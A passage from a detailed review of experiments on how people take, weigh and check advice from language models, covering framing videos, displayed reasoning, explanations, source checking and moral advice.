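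Participants did not adjust to the quality of the advice they received. Those who happened to get more accurate advice were not measurably more willing to take it, and the average switch rate rose slightly, from 57 per cent in the first 20 questions to 60 per cent in the last 20. This is weak evidence of poor judgment, because nobody told them which answers were right. Jones and colleagues found the same insensitivity in conversations without feedback, where an adviser that was always wrong persuaded people 48 per cent of the time and one that was always right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time. With feedback, the wrong adviser's rate was 21 per cent and the right one's was 67 per cent.

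The stakes were also low, since nobody was penalized for a wrong answer about Colombia. People may weigh a contradiction differently when it concerns their health or money. The finding on consciousness has a further weakness because it depends on one slider question about a difficult idea. Half the participants answered 6 or lower out of 100, which left little variation among them to correlate with switching.

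### Attempts to go further

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* repeated the question about consciousness with 1,736 people in Poland, but didn't test whether their beliefs were linked to switching answers.

*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel, 2026) comes closest to a causal follow-up. In this experiment, 462 working adults answered six questions about the populations of pairs of countries, and an AI recommended whichever country they had not chosen. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the AI first acknowledged their point of view and called their answer understandable. The others got the same recommendation in neutral terms. The warmer message made the AI seem more socially intelligent (3.5 out of 5, against 2.9). It also made participants more likely to switch to the AI's answer, raising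 the rate from 26.3 to 39.4 per cent when the AI was right and from 24.2 to 32.3 per cent when it was wrong. The increase was larger when the AI was right, but the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance.

Switching more often did not help participants overall. Their first answers were right 64 per cent of the time, so the AI, which always contradicted them, was right only 36 per cent of the time. If the two message groups started out equally accurate, switching lowered accuracy by about six points in both.

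People's beliefs changed when the experiment changed the AI's manner. But the warmer message was also longer, more personal and more flattering, and any of these features could have made people switch answers more often without changing how they thought about the AI. The AI's accuracy depended entirely on the participant's first answer, so the experiment also can't show how people would respond to a better or worse adviser.

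To test the 2024 findings causally, researchers would have to raise one group's belief in a model's intelligence without raising belief in its feelings, and do the reverse for another group. They would also have to set the accuracy of the advice independently of participants' answers, at more than one level, so that switching could help some people and hurt others. Asking participants how sure they were before they saw the advice would help separate belief in the model from self-doubt. Paying them for correct answers would show whether the associations hold when mistakes cost them money.

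One of Colombatto and Fleming's experiments offers a partial template for testing folk theories. Participants watched two algorithms, one right 79 per cent of the time and the other 54 per cent. The researchers then made the two equally accurate, but participants still judged the first to be more confident in its choices and rated it as more trustworthy. This experiment changed what people believed about a machine's record, whereas a test of a folk theory would have to keep the record the same and change what people think the machine is.

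It can be hard to change which mental capacities people attribute to language models. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that described the models in either human or computational terms, and the wording made no difference to the capacities they attributed. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, had more success with short videos.

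## Videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to watch a video presenting language models as machines, as tools or as companions, or to watch no video. They ran the experiment twice, and the second time participants also answered factual questions with a model's help. Because the assignment was random, prior trust in technology is unlikely to explain the differences between groups, though it might explain those in the population experiment.

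### Three stances and three scripts

The videos draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of three stances that people can take towards anything that behaves in a complicated way. Someone taking the physical stance towards one of Kempton's thermostats expects the furnace to come on because a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit. Someone taking the design stance expects it to come on because a thermostat's job is to keep the room at its setting. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thermostat as an agent that wants the room at 68 degrees and believes it is colder. All three stances lead to the same prediction, and people can take the intentional stance without thinking that the thermostat feels the cold.

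In the machine video, based on the physical stance, the narrator says that language models "simply predict what word comes next" and explains how they weigh the context and pick from the most likely words. In the tool video, based on the design stance, the narrator lists uses such as summarising text and gives tips for getting better results. In the companion video, based on the intentional stance, the narrator compares a model to "a close friend who truly cares about you" and calls models "social and intelligent beings". These descriptions go well beyond Dennett's intentional stance, which doesn't require anyone to believe that a system has feelings.

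Each video lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator. The introductions, endings and passages on how models learn from data were similar. But the machine and tool videos showed the model as a labelled box, while the companion video showed it as a robot, so the picture itself may have had some effect.

The videos only loosely match the folk theories in this field. The machine video contains the facts behind the pattern-matcher theory, but the narrator never concludes that models understand nothing, and even compares a model's "attention" to the viewer's own. The companion video encourages people to see a model as a being with feelings and also praises its intelligence. None of the videos presents the reasoner theory, which gives people the clearest reason to re-examine their own answer when a model disagrees.

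### Beliefs after five minutes

The first experiment, in November 2024, involved 470 American adults who knew little about AI. They rated from 1 to 7 how capable language models were of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired. The researchers used the pattern of answers to group these capacities as cognitive, emotional or physiological.

People who watched the companion video rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. They rated emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62. Ratings of physiological capacities, such as getting hungry, stayed close to 1 in every group. The companion video therefore raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each, though even its viewers mostly doubted that models have feelings.

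Some of this rise may reflect people repeating what they had just heard. The instructions told viewers to base their ratings on their prior experience and on what they had learned from the video. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, separates out five capacities that the companion video mentioned, such as knowing things and having a personality. Viewers of that video rated these about one point higher than people who saw no video (5.12 against 4.13), and rated the other 35 capacities 0.39 points higher (3.05 against 2.66). The smaller difference is better evidence that beliefs changed, because viewers had to infer that a caring model might also have intentions or tell right from wrong.

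The machine video did not measurably lower viewers' ratings. Its viewers gave mental capacities, such as knowing and remembering, an average rating of 4.54, compared with 4.58 among people who saw no video. So people can learn that a model predicts the next word and still credit it with as much knowledge as before.

People who credited models with more intelligence did not necessarily trust them more. When asked whether they trusted the results from language models, viewers of the tool video averaged 4.77 out of 7 and viewers of the companion video 4.31, with the other groups in between. The videos' endings may have contributed to this difference. The tool video ends with the narrator talking about how to get reliable information, while the companion video ends with the narrator saying that people need to know when they can trust models, which implies that sometimes they can't.

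### Answering questions with Theta

In August 2025 the researchers showed the same videos to new groups totaling 604 people, none of whom used language models more than about twice a week. This time participants also answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. One asked whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans (they don't). Below each question was a reply of about 100 words attributed to a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these replies with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

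Half of the replies were correct and half were wrong, and half of each group contradicted themselves. One correct but self-contradictory reply first says that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentions a complete government ban on diving there, then describes licensed diving tours.

The companion video again raised the capacities people attributed to models, but it hardly affected their answers. Participants chose the same answer as Theta 76.6 per cent of the time after the companion video, 75.1 per cent after the machine video, 74.4 per cent after the tool video and 75.8 per cent after no video. These differences could easily be due to chance.

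Agreement is not the same as switching. Participants saw Theta's reply before giving any answer of their own, so nobody knows when it contradicted what they would have said. Still, the design allows a rough conversion. Because Theta was right on a random half of the questions, it would have disagreed with a person's unaided answer about half the time, however much the person knew. If *s* is the switch rate in those disagreements, and nobody abandons an answer that Theta shares, then

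agreement = 1/2 + *s*/2

and the overall agreement rate of 75.5 per cent implies a switch rate of about 51 per cent. The rates in the four groups would run from about 49 to 53 per cent. This is not far from the 58 per cent in the population experiment, but the assumption is shaky when a reply contradicts itself, because the contradiction might talk someone out of an answer they already held.

Participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (79.7 per cent) than when it was right (70.7 per cent), a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. Chen and colleagues suggest that people held false beliefs about these topics, as many probably do about gorillas. The figures are consistent with participants getting 59 per cent of the questions wrong unaided and switching to Theta's answer in half of their disagreements, whether it was right or wrong. Other combinations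 of these two rates also fit, and the researchers could have distinguished between them only by recording each participant's answers before showing Theta's.

### When a reply contradicts itself

Participants noticed many of the contradictions. They agreed with 85.2 per cent of consistent replies and 62.3 per cent of self-contradictory ones. The machine video widened this gap. Its viewers agreed with 87.3 per cent of consistent replies and 57.1 per cent of self-contradictory ones. The other three groups agreed with about 64 per cent of self-contradictory replies.

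Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of models as machines may help people stay vigilant. This is plausible, and their registered analysis plan included a test of whether the effect of consistency varied between videos. But in the first experiment, the machine video did not change which mental capacities people attributed to models, so if it made people more careful, it probably did so in some other way. In that experiment, only people who watched the machine video took a short quiz on how models generate text. If the researchers repeated the quiz in the second experiment, it may have made people read more closely.

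The greater vigilance probably didn't make the machine group more accurate. The researchers report accuracy for each kind of reply, but not for each video group. Across all participants, accuracy was 45.1 per cent on questions with consistent replies and 44.9 per cent on questions with self-contradictory ones. So agreement fell by 23 points when replies contradicted themselves, and accuracy stayed where it was. (Copying every one of Theta's replies would have scored 50 per cent.)

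This follows from the design. Let *r* be the share of self-contradictory replies that are right. If people reject an extra share *q* of these replies, without telling right ones from wrong ones, they gain a correct answer whenever the rejected reply was wrong and lose one whenever it was right:

change in accuracy = *q*(1 − 2*r*)

In the experiment, half of the self-contradictory replies were right (*r* = 0.5), so the change in accuracy is zero. If only 30 per cent had been right, the machine group's extra seven points of rejection would have raised its accuracy on those questions by 2.8 points, and if 70 per cent had been right, they would have lowered it by the same amount. Outside the laboratory, self-contradictory replies may well be wrong more often than other replies, but rejecting more of them improves accuracy on two-option questions only if they are wrong more than half the time.

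A contradiction is usually a better reason to check an answer than to pick the opposite one, and participants seem to have felt this. They spent about 77 seconds on questions with self-contradictory replies, compared with 57 seconds on the others, and were about twice as likely to write down a follow-up question for Theta (43 per cent against 22). They were heeding Theta in the broad sense of looking again, but it could not answer their questions.

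### Earlier attempts with motives and wording

Two earlier teams also tried to change how people saw an AI system. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. They told some people that it cared about them, some that it would try to deceive them, and some that it had no motives. About half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

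According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88 per cent of people told that the chatbot was caring believed it, but only 44 per cent of those told that it was manipulative did. Among GPT-3 users, those told it was caring rated its trustworthiness at 5.13 out of 7, compared with 4.59 for those told it had no motives and 3.81 for those told it was manipulative. The first group also thought it gave better mental health advice. With ELIZA, all three groups rated trustworthiness at about 2. Most of ELIZA's users strongly agreed that it often talked nonsense, and a description evidently can't make people trust a chatbot that does.

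The researchers also looked for changes in how people talked to the chatbot. The published statistics for GPT-3 only partly support the feedback loop described by MIT News, in which people who thought the chatbot was caring wrote more positively and its replies became more positive too. Among people who thought the chatbot was manipulative, messages became more negative on both sides. Among those who thought it was caring, the users' messages showed no measurable trend, and the chatbot's became more positive on only one of the two measures. The researchers grouped people by what they had come to believe, not by what they had been told, so a conversation that went badly may have caused the suspicion. The experiment didn't test whether people followed the chatbot's advice or whether the advice was good.

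Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people eight pairs of invented AI products, such as two drone systems or two health apps. They described one product in each pair, chosen at random, in human-like language, for instance by saying that it knows or decides things, and the other in mechanical language. When people chose the product they would trust more for their own use, they picked the one with the human-like description 51 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from half.

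The wording seemed to matter for some products. People were somewhat more likely to choose recommendation systems and personal assistants described in human-like terms, while in the first of two rounds they preferred drones described in mechanical terms. With so many products compared, a few such differences would appear by chance, and the drone preference did not recur in the second round. The products' functions mattered far more. In one pair of shopping assistants, about four in five people in the first round chose the same product, however the researchers described it. Several participants commented that they trusted neither product in a pair and had picked the one that would do less harm if it failed.

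Inie and colleagues didn't measure whether the human-like wording made people think that a product had more of a mind. The wording may have failed to change their beliefs, as it did in Stone's experiment with news stories, or it may have changed beliefs that had little effect on trust. Chen and colleagues measured both beliefs and behaviour, so their results better show whether a message fails to change beliefs or changes beliefs without changing behaviour.

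### From a changed belief to a changed answer

One video changed people's beliefs about models' minds but had no clear effect on their answers. A different video affected some of their answers, with no clear change in those beliefs. The expected effect was too small for the experiment to detect, so what people think a model is could still influence whether they rely on it.

Across all the groups, people who credited models with more cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often, while ratings of emotional capacities did not predict agreement. Each extra point on the cognitive scale was associated with about 1.18 times the odds of agreeing. The companion video raised cognitive ratings by about 0.53 points in the first experiment. If the relationship were entirely causal, that increase would multiply the odds by about 1.09, raising agreement by only 1.6 percentage points from a starting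 rate of 75 per cent. The companion group's observed agreement rate was 1.5 points above the average of the other three. With about 1,200 answers in each group, chance could easily move a group's rate by two points in either direction, so the result is compatible with either a small causal effect or none.

The companion video was also poorly suited to detecting an effect of intelligence attribution, because it raised experience attribution by the same amount. In the population experiment, people who attributed more feeling to ChatGPT switched less often. If both attributions causally affected switching, the video's effects through them would have worked against each other.

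Other attempts to change people's understanding of AI have had similarly limited effects. In the experiment in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model being trained. Afterwards they reported higher AI literacy than a control group, but trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, perhaps because both had heard about AI's limitations. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to teach people which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. The teaching did not make them more accurate when they used the model. The paper suggests that this approach can still work, and that the earlier attempt failed because of how it identified the model's patterns of failure, before the teaching began.

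What people see a model do can also weaken a video's message. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, some participants rated models' capacities before working with Theta and others afterwards. Among those who had watched the companion video, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 before the task and 5.41 after it. The difference was only just significant, and the tool group showed a similar one. But if it is real, answering eight questions with an unreliable model removed most of the companion video's effect.

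## Showing people the model's reasons

None of the videos presented the reasoner theory, but chatbots themselves may encourage it. Most give reasons for their answers, and many display some "thinking" before they reply. People who see this may conclude that the model has worked the question out. They may also find a step they can check, which they couldn't do with a bare answer. Reasons could therefore lead people to follow a model more often just because it seems more credible, or help them find out whether it is right.

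### Thinking on display

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested how displayed thinking affects people's impressions of a chatbot. Participants told it about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before each reply, some saw five seconds of thinking about giving emotional support, some saw thinking about using expert knowledge, and the rest saw none. All three versions used the same prompts to generate the advice. Participants found the chatbot warmer and more empathic after the emotional thinking, and more competent and trustworthy after the expert thinking. They described the version without thinking as unengaging.

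The displayed text contained hardly any reasoning. When one user felt guilty about neglecting their parents, the chatbot wrote in its "thinking" that it aimed to offer expert guidance based on psychological studies. It then suggested setting aside time each week for calls or visits. People evidently credit a chatbot with competence partly because of what it says it intends to do. But Cox and colleagues measured people's impressions, not whether they took the advice, and people had not given answers of their own for the chatbot to contradict.

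### Explained advice carries more weight

In an experiment by Rebholz, Koop and Hütter (2024, *Conversational User Interfaces*), 472 university students estimated quantities such as how many soccer pitches it would take to hold everyone in Germany. They then saw ChatGPT's estimate and gave a final one. The researchers varied whether the advice came with an explanation and whether students could press a button for more information. Both the explanation and the button increased the weight students gave ChatGPT's estimates. According to In-Mind, students gave those estimates more weight than their own, which means a weight of advice above 0.5.

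Rebholz reports in *The Key Role of Interaction with Algorithms in Augmented Judgment and Decision-Making* that explanations were no more persuasive when students pressed a button to get them. Students may have liked having the option, much as people used a forecasting algorithm more when they could adjust it slightly. Koop (2024) lists only one outcome in a poster on the experiment, the weight of advice, which doesn't show whether explanations made ChatGPT seem more like a reasoner or whether giving its advice more weight made students' estimates more accurate.

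In an older experiment, by contrast, a written justification did not significantly change how much weight students gave the advice, and neither did its correctness. The experiment, reported in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects.

### Right answers and wrong ones

Two later experiments separate people's responses to right and wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with replies from a fictitious model called Theta. Half the replies were wrong. Some included an explanation, some links to sources, some both, and some only the answer. This experiment and the later one with videos measured whether people agreed with the model, not whether they switched to its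 answer.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used harder problems, from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The 125 participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems, so they usually had no answer of their own for the AI to contradict. They judged whether the AI's answers were correct, and earned a bonus for each right judgment. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The second group also saw the AI's reasoning trace (the text a model generates while working towards an answer), the third a summary of the trace, the fourth an argument for the answer, and the fifth arguments for and against it.

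| What people saw | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| with explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| with sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5.2 |
| with both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 3.0 |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| with reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| with summary of trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
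| with argument for | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| with arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

Two of the differences are negative because Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Since half of Theta's answers were right, participants' accuracy was 50 per cent plus half the difference in the table. It was 44.5 per cent with the answer only, 47.7 with an explanation and 52.6 with sources.

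Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with 69.7 per cent of the replies containing these explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of wrong replies with consistent explanations. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so this experiment can't show whether contradictions would also have made people less likely to accept right answers, as they did in the experiment with videos.

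Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but they did not accept more wrong ones. They also told the two apart as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. With 25 people in each group, though, many of these differences could be due to chance.

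The researchers also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When participants found an explanation helpful, they judged 87 per cent of the answers correct and were right 56 per cent of the time. When they didn't, they judged 36 per cent of the answers correct and were right 67 per cent of the time. Feeling that they had followed the reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct.

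### Brazil's share of South America

One of Kim and colleagues' questions was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Suppose someone thinks so, and a chatbot answers no without giving a reason. They can only weigh their own confidence against the chatbot's record. If it is usually right about populations, switching to its answer makes sense, but they can't tell whether this is one of its mistakes.

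Now suppose the chatbot adds that Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 440 million people. That is 48 per cent, so if the figures are right, the person is wrong. They can look the figures up or compare them with what they already know. If 213 million were two thirds of the total, the other countries would have only about 107 million people, and Colombia and Argentina come close to that on their own. So the person can change their answer without having to trust the chatbot.

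A fluent but wrong reason can have the opposite effect. Suppose someone rightly thinks the answer is no, but the chatbot says yes, arguing that Brazil is the continent's largest country, covers nearly half its land and contains its biggest city, and therefore has about 70 per cent of its people. The facts about size are true, but they don't show how many people live elsewhere. Someone who takes them as support may abandon a correct answer, unless they look for the step that settles the question and find that it is the 70 per cent figure, which the chatbot gave without evidence.

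Theta's actual wrong reply was easier to catch. The reply was yes, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, and several participants noticed that the first number is only about half the second. If the reply had put Brazil's population at 300 million, the arithmetic would have supported the answer, and participants would have needed a source to find the mistake. Reasons help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if people can check the step that the answer depends on. Being able to check some other step may make a wrong answer more convincing.

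A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose a person can settle a share *c* of their disagreements with a model by checking, and checking always gives the right result. In the rest, they switch with frequency *s*, whether the model is right or wrong. Then

switch rate when the model is right = *c* + (1 − *c*)*s*

switch rate when the model is wrong = (1 − *c*)*s*

and discrimination is simply *c*. A reason that only sounds good raises *s*, which does nothing for discrimination.

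If a person and a model are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 42 of every 100 questions. Each is right on 21 of those, so more persuasive reasons leave the person's accuracy at 70 per cent on average. Reasons that let the person check 40 per cent of the disagreements raise it to 78.4 per cent. With the earlier model that is right 90 per cent of the time, persuasion also helps. Raising *s*, the share of disagreements on which the person sides with the model, from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the person's accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent. Leaving *s* at 0.5 and checking 40 per cent of the disagreements increases it to 86.8 per cent.

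Many people don't check a model's sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Part of this gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open sources.

The researchers had also watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. A participant accepted ChatGPT's answer, then checked sources, found that ChatGPT had the board size wrong, and corrected the answer. The participant could look up the mistaken step without redoing the whole calculation.

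Showing people evidence without a verdict may help them check a claim. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which people judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker helped them in one of ten ways. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence. Its verdicts were right for 60.5 per cent of these, while the majority verdict of people working without help was right for 71.3 per cent.

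Showing people only the fact-checker's search results and quotations from them helped when its verdict was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. When people also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. The benefit of seeing only the evidence disappeared as people improved with practice, and by then the kinds of help that steered them more strongly towards an answer were making them less accurate.

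### Flaws that readers miss

How easily people can spot an error in a model's reasoning depends on the kind of error. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online participants an image, a short description of a situation, and a model's moral verdict with its reasoning. The reasoning was sound in some cases, and in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

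Participants reported an error in 69 per cent of the reasoning chains with contradictions and 66 per cent of those with invented details, but in only 39 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of the sound chains. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, or an invented detail by looking at the image, but has to know what should have been there to notice a missing step. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common flaw in reasoning from six models.

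Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "it is evident that", lowered participants' odds of reporting an error by about 39 per cent, but didn't measurably change how much they agreed with the verdict.

Park and colleagues conclude that people trust a model when they agree with its verdict, even if its reasoning is flawed. Trust and agreement were closely correlated (0.82), but participants also agreed less when the reasoning was flawed. Their average agreement was 4.2 out of 7 when the reasoning was sound, 4.0 when a step was missing, and about 3.5 when it contained a contradiction or an invented detail. No group saw a verdict without reasoning, so the experiment can't show that flawed reasoning is more misleading than none. The main results also combine right and wrong verdicts, so they don't show whether people who noticed flaws made better judgments.

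*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a similar problem among people who reviewed the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. Six participants used the record of an agent's steps to find errors. Six, including two who had also found errors, accepted a wrong result because the steps seemed reasonable. One participant wanted the agent's assumptions to be easier to see, which would let readers check some of the steps that are otherwise missing.

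### Radiologists and step-by-step diagnoses

Experts should be better at checking a model's reasoning, since they know what it ought to contain. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, which gave either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

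Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong.

When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 80 per cent of the time if it came first in a list, but only 30.4 per cent of the time if it came with step-by-step reasoning. The figure was almost the same, 30.6 per cent, for those who saw little explanation, so the radiologists probably caught most of the errors through their own expertise.

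Step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more likely to follow GPT-4 when it was right. They did so 91 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on whether its explanation was also right, compared with 81 to 90 per cent when it gave only a brief answer. These figures, too, measure how often radiologists agreed with the model, not how often they changed their answer to match it.

GPT-4's advice was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, with 80 per cent of cases right compared with 75 per cent when it didn't. At the rates above, that difference could account for between 1 and 4.5 points of the 7.2-point advantage. The step-by-step group still did better when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. But in the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, the group's advantage was no longer significant.

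### What an explanation reveals about the model

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. Many explanations aren't meant to do this. To produce Theta's replies, Kim and colleagues told ChatGPT which answer to defend and asked it to explain why that answer was correct. ChatGPT produced fluent explanations for both "yes" and "no" on the same question. The explanations couldn't have described how Theta chose its answers, because the researchers chose those answers. Yet one participant complained that the one-sentence replies "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion", which suggests that the participant thought the longer replies did.

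Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment were no better at recognising a faithful explanation. They said 83 per cent of the time that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the reasoning trace. But DeepSeek R1 had produced both the answers and the traces. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterwards and played no part in finding the answers.

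A reasoning trace should be more informative, because the model generates it first and then predicts the answer partly from it. But Palod and colleagues cite research showing that a correct trace is only loosely related to a correct answer, and that traces don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might choose an option because it comes first in a list, then produce reasoning that never mentions the order. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also tend to show users what appears to be a summary of the trace instead of the full trace.

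Visible reasoning is therefore weak evidence for the reasoner theory. We would expect plausible reasons from a model that worked through a problem, but also from one that reached its answer some other way and was then asked to justify it. None of these experiments tested whether people treat visible reasons as evidence that a model reasons. Cox and colleagues came closest by measuring how competent the chatbot seemed. Palod and colleagues asked only whether people felt they understood how the AI had reached its answer. The others measured responses such as agreement, accuracy, trust or the weight people gave to advice. Explanations may have made people more willing to follow a model by changing what they thought it was, or by giving them more arguments for its answer.

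If a person can check a chatbot's argument, it matters less whether the argument reflects how the chatbot reached its answer. Brazil's 213 million people are 48 per cent of 440 million however the chatbot arrived at the figures. If a chatbot tells the tenant with the deposit letter that a particular section of the law allows the landlord 30 days, the tenant can read that section. If it says it has carefully weighed many similar cases, the tenant has nothing to look up, and the claim may not describe what the chatbot did.

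## Disagreement about moral and personal choices

The tenant with the deposit letter can look up the law that a chatbot cites, but moral disagreements are often harder to settle. Suppose someone promises to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. They decide to keep the promise, but a chatbot tells them to take the higher offer. They already know both prices and what they promised, so looking up facts won't tell them whether to follow the chatbot's advice.

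### How far advice moves a moral judgement

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments that used this dilemma and others like it with people in the UK. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice.

In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice from either ChatGPT or a supposed philosopher called Frederick Shields. People who read selfish advice answered 13 to 15 points more selfishly than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the name on the advice made no measurable difference to their answers. They didn't answer before seeing the advice, so the advice could not contradict an answer they had already given.

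In the second experiment, 490 participants first gave their own answer to a dilemma. They then tried out a model called AdviceAI, which gave half of them sensible help and the other half nonsense. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the nonsense version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Finally, participants saw AdviceAI's advice on the dilemma they had answered.

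Based on the published coefficients, selfish advice moved people about 17.6 points towards the selfish option, whichever version of AdviceAI they had used. Altruistic advice moved them towards the altruistic option by about 6 points after the sensible version and 11 after the useless one, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers chose two dilemmas on which advice had worked well in the first experiment, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

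Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasters, by contrast, often abandoned a model after seeing its mistakes. But they had to decide whether to rely on it before seeing its next forecasts, whereas people using AdviceAI could read the new advice and judge it. After they read it, their average rating of the useless version's quality rose from −33 to about 1, on a scale from −50 to 50.

The third experiment, with 663 people, tested whether AdviceAI's reasons mattered. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option, while participants' first answers leaned strongly altruistic, so it contradicted most of them. One group saw the recommendation with the original reasons, another with a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

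The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option. With good reasons, the shift was about 10 points, judging by the averages, but this was not significantly different from the shift without reasons. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points away from the selfish option, which the researchers had not predicted.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a model's moral advice if it seems good enough, and stop when they notice something wrong with it. The second claim is well supported, but the first is less certain because anyone advised to sell the laptop for an extra $100 can see why without an explanation. AdviceAI's bare recommendation may have led people to reconsider a reason they already knew, rather than to take its word for it. A recommendation with a less obvious reason would be a better test.

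The researchers varied the adviser's name, record and reasons, but didn't ask participants what kind of thing they thought AdviceAI was.

### Less trust, equal influence

Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, found a similar gap between trust and influence in two studies at Brown University. In the first, 196 people read about a prisoner seeking parole and a defendant pleading insanity, and rated their support for each request. They then read an argument for one side, from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and rated their support again. The arguments shifted their support by 5 to 9 points out of 100, and the AI label made no measurable difference to the shift. But people approved of the AI advisor less, by 8 points in the parole case and 10 in the insanity case, though only the gap in the insanity case was statistically significant.

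In the second study, 211 people heard both advisers argue opposite sides of one case. Again the two were about equally persuasive. Participants thought the human was only slightly more competent and reliable than the AI (3.47 against 3.14 out of 5), but considerably more ethical, sincere and benevolent (3.48 against 2.54). Neither kind of trust was related to how far people's opinions shifted, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.03.

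In the population experiment, by contrast, people who trusted ChatGPT's advice more also switched more often. Participants saw no arguments, so they had little besides their opinion of ChatGPT to base their decisions on. Aydin and Malle gave people an argument they could judge on its merits. Their measure, one or two shifts on a slider, was also much noisier than the population experiment's 15 decisions, which would weaken any correlation.

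Many of these participants already leaned the way the argument pointed, so the averages combine people who agreed with it and people who disagreed. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) separated the two groups. About 350 people at the University of Regensburg made four moral choices. After each choice, they read two sentences of advice for or against it, supposedly from ChatGPT or an earlier participant, and said how likely they were to choose the same way again.

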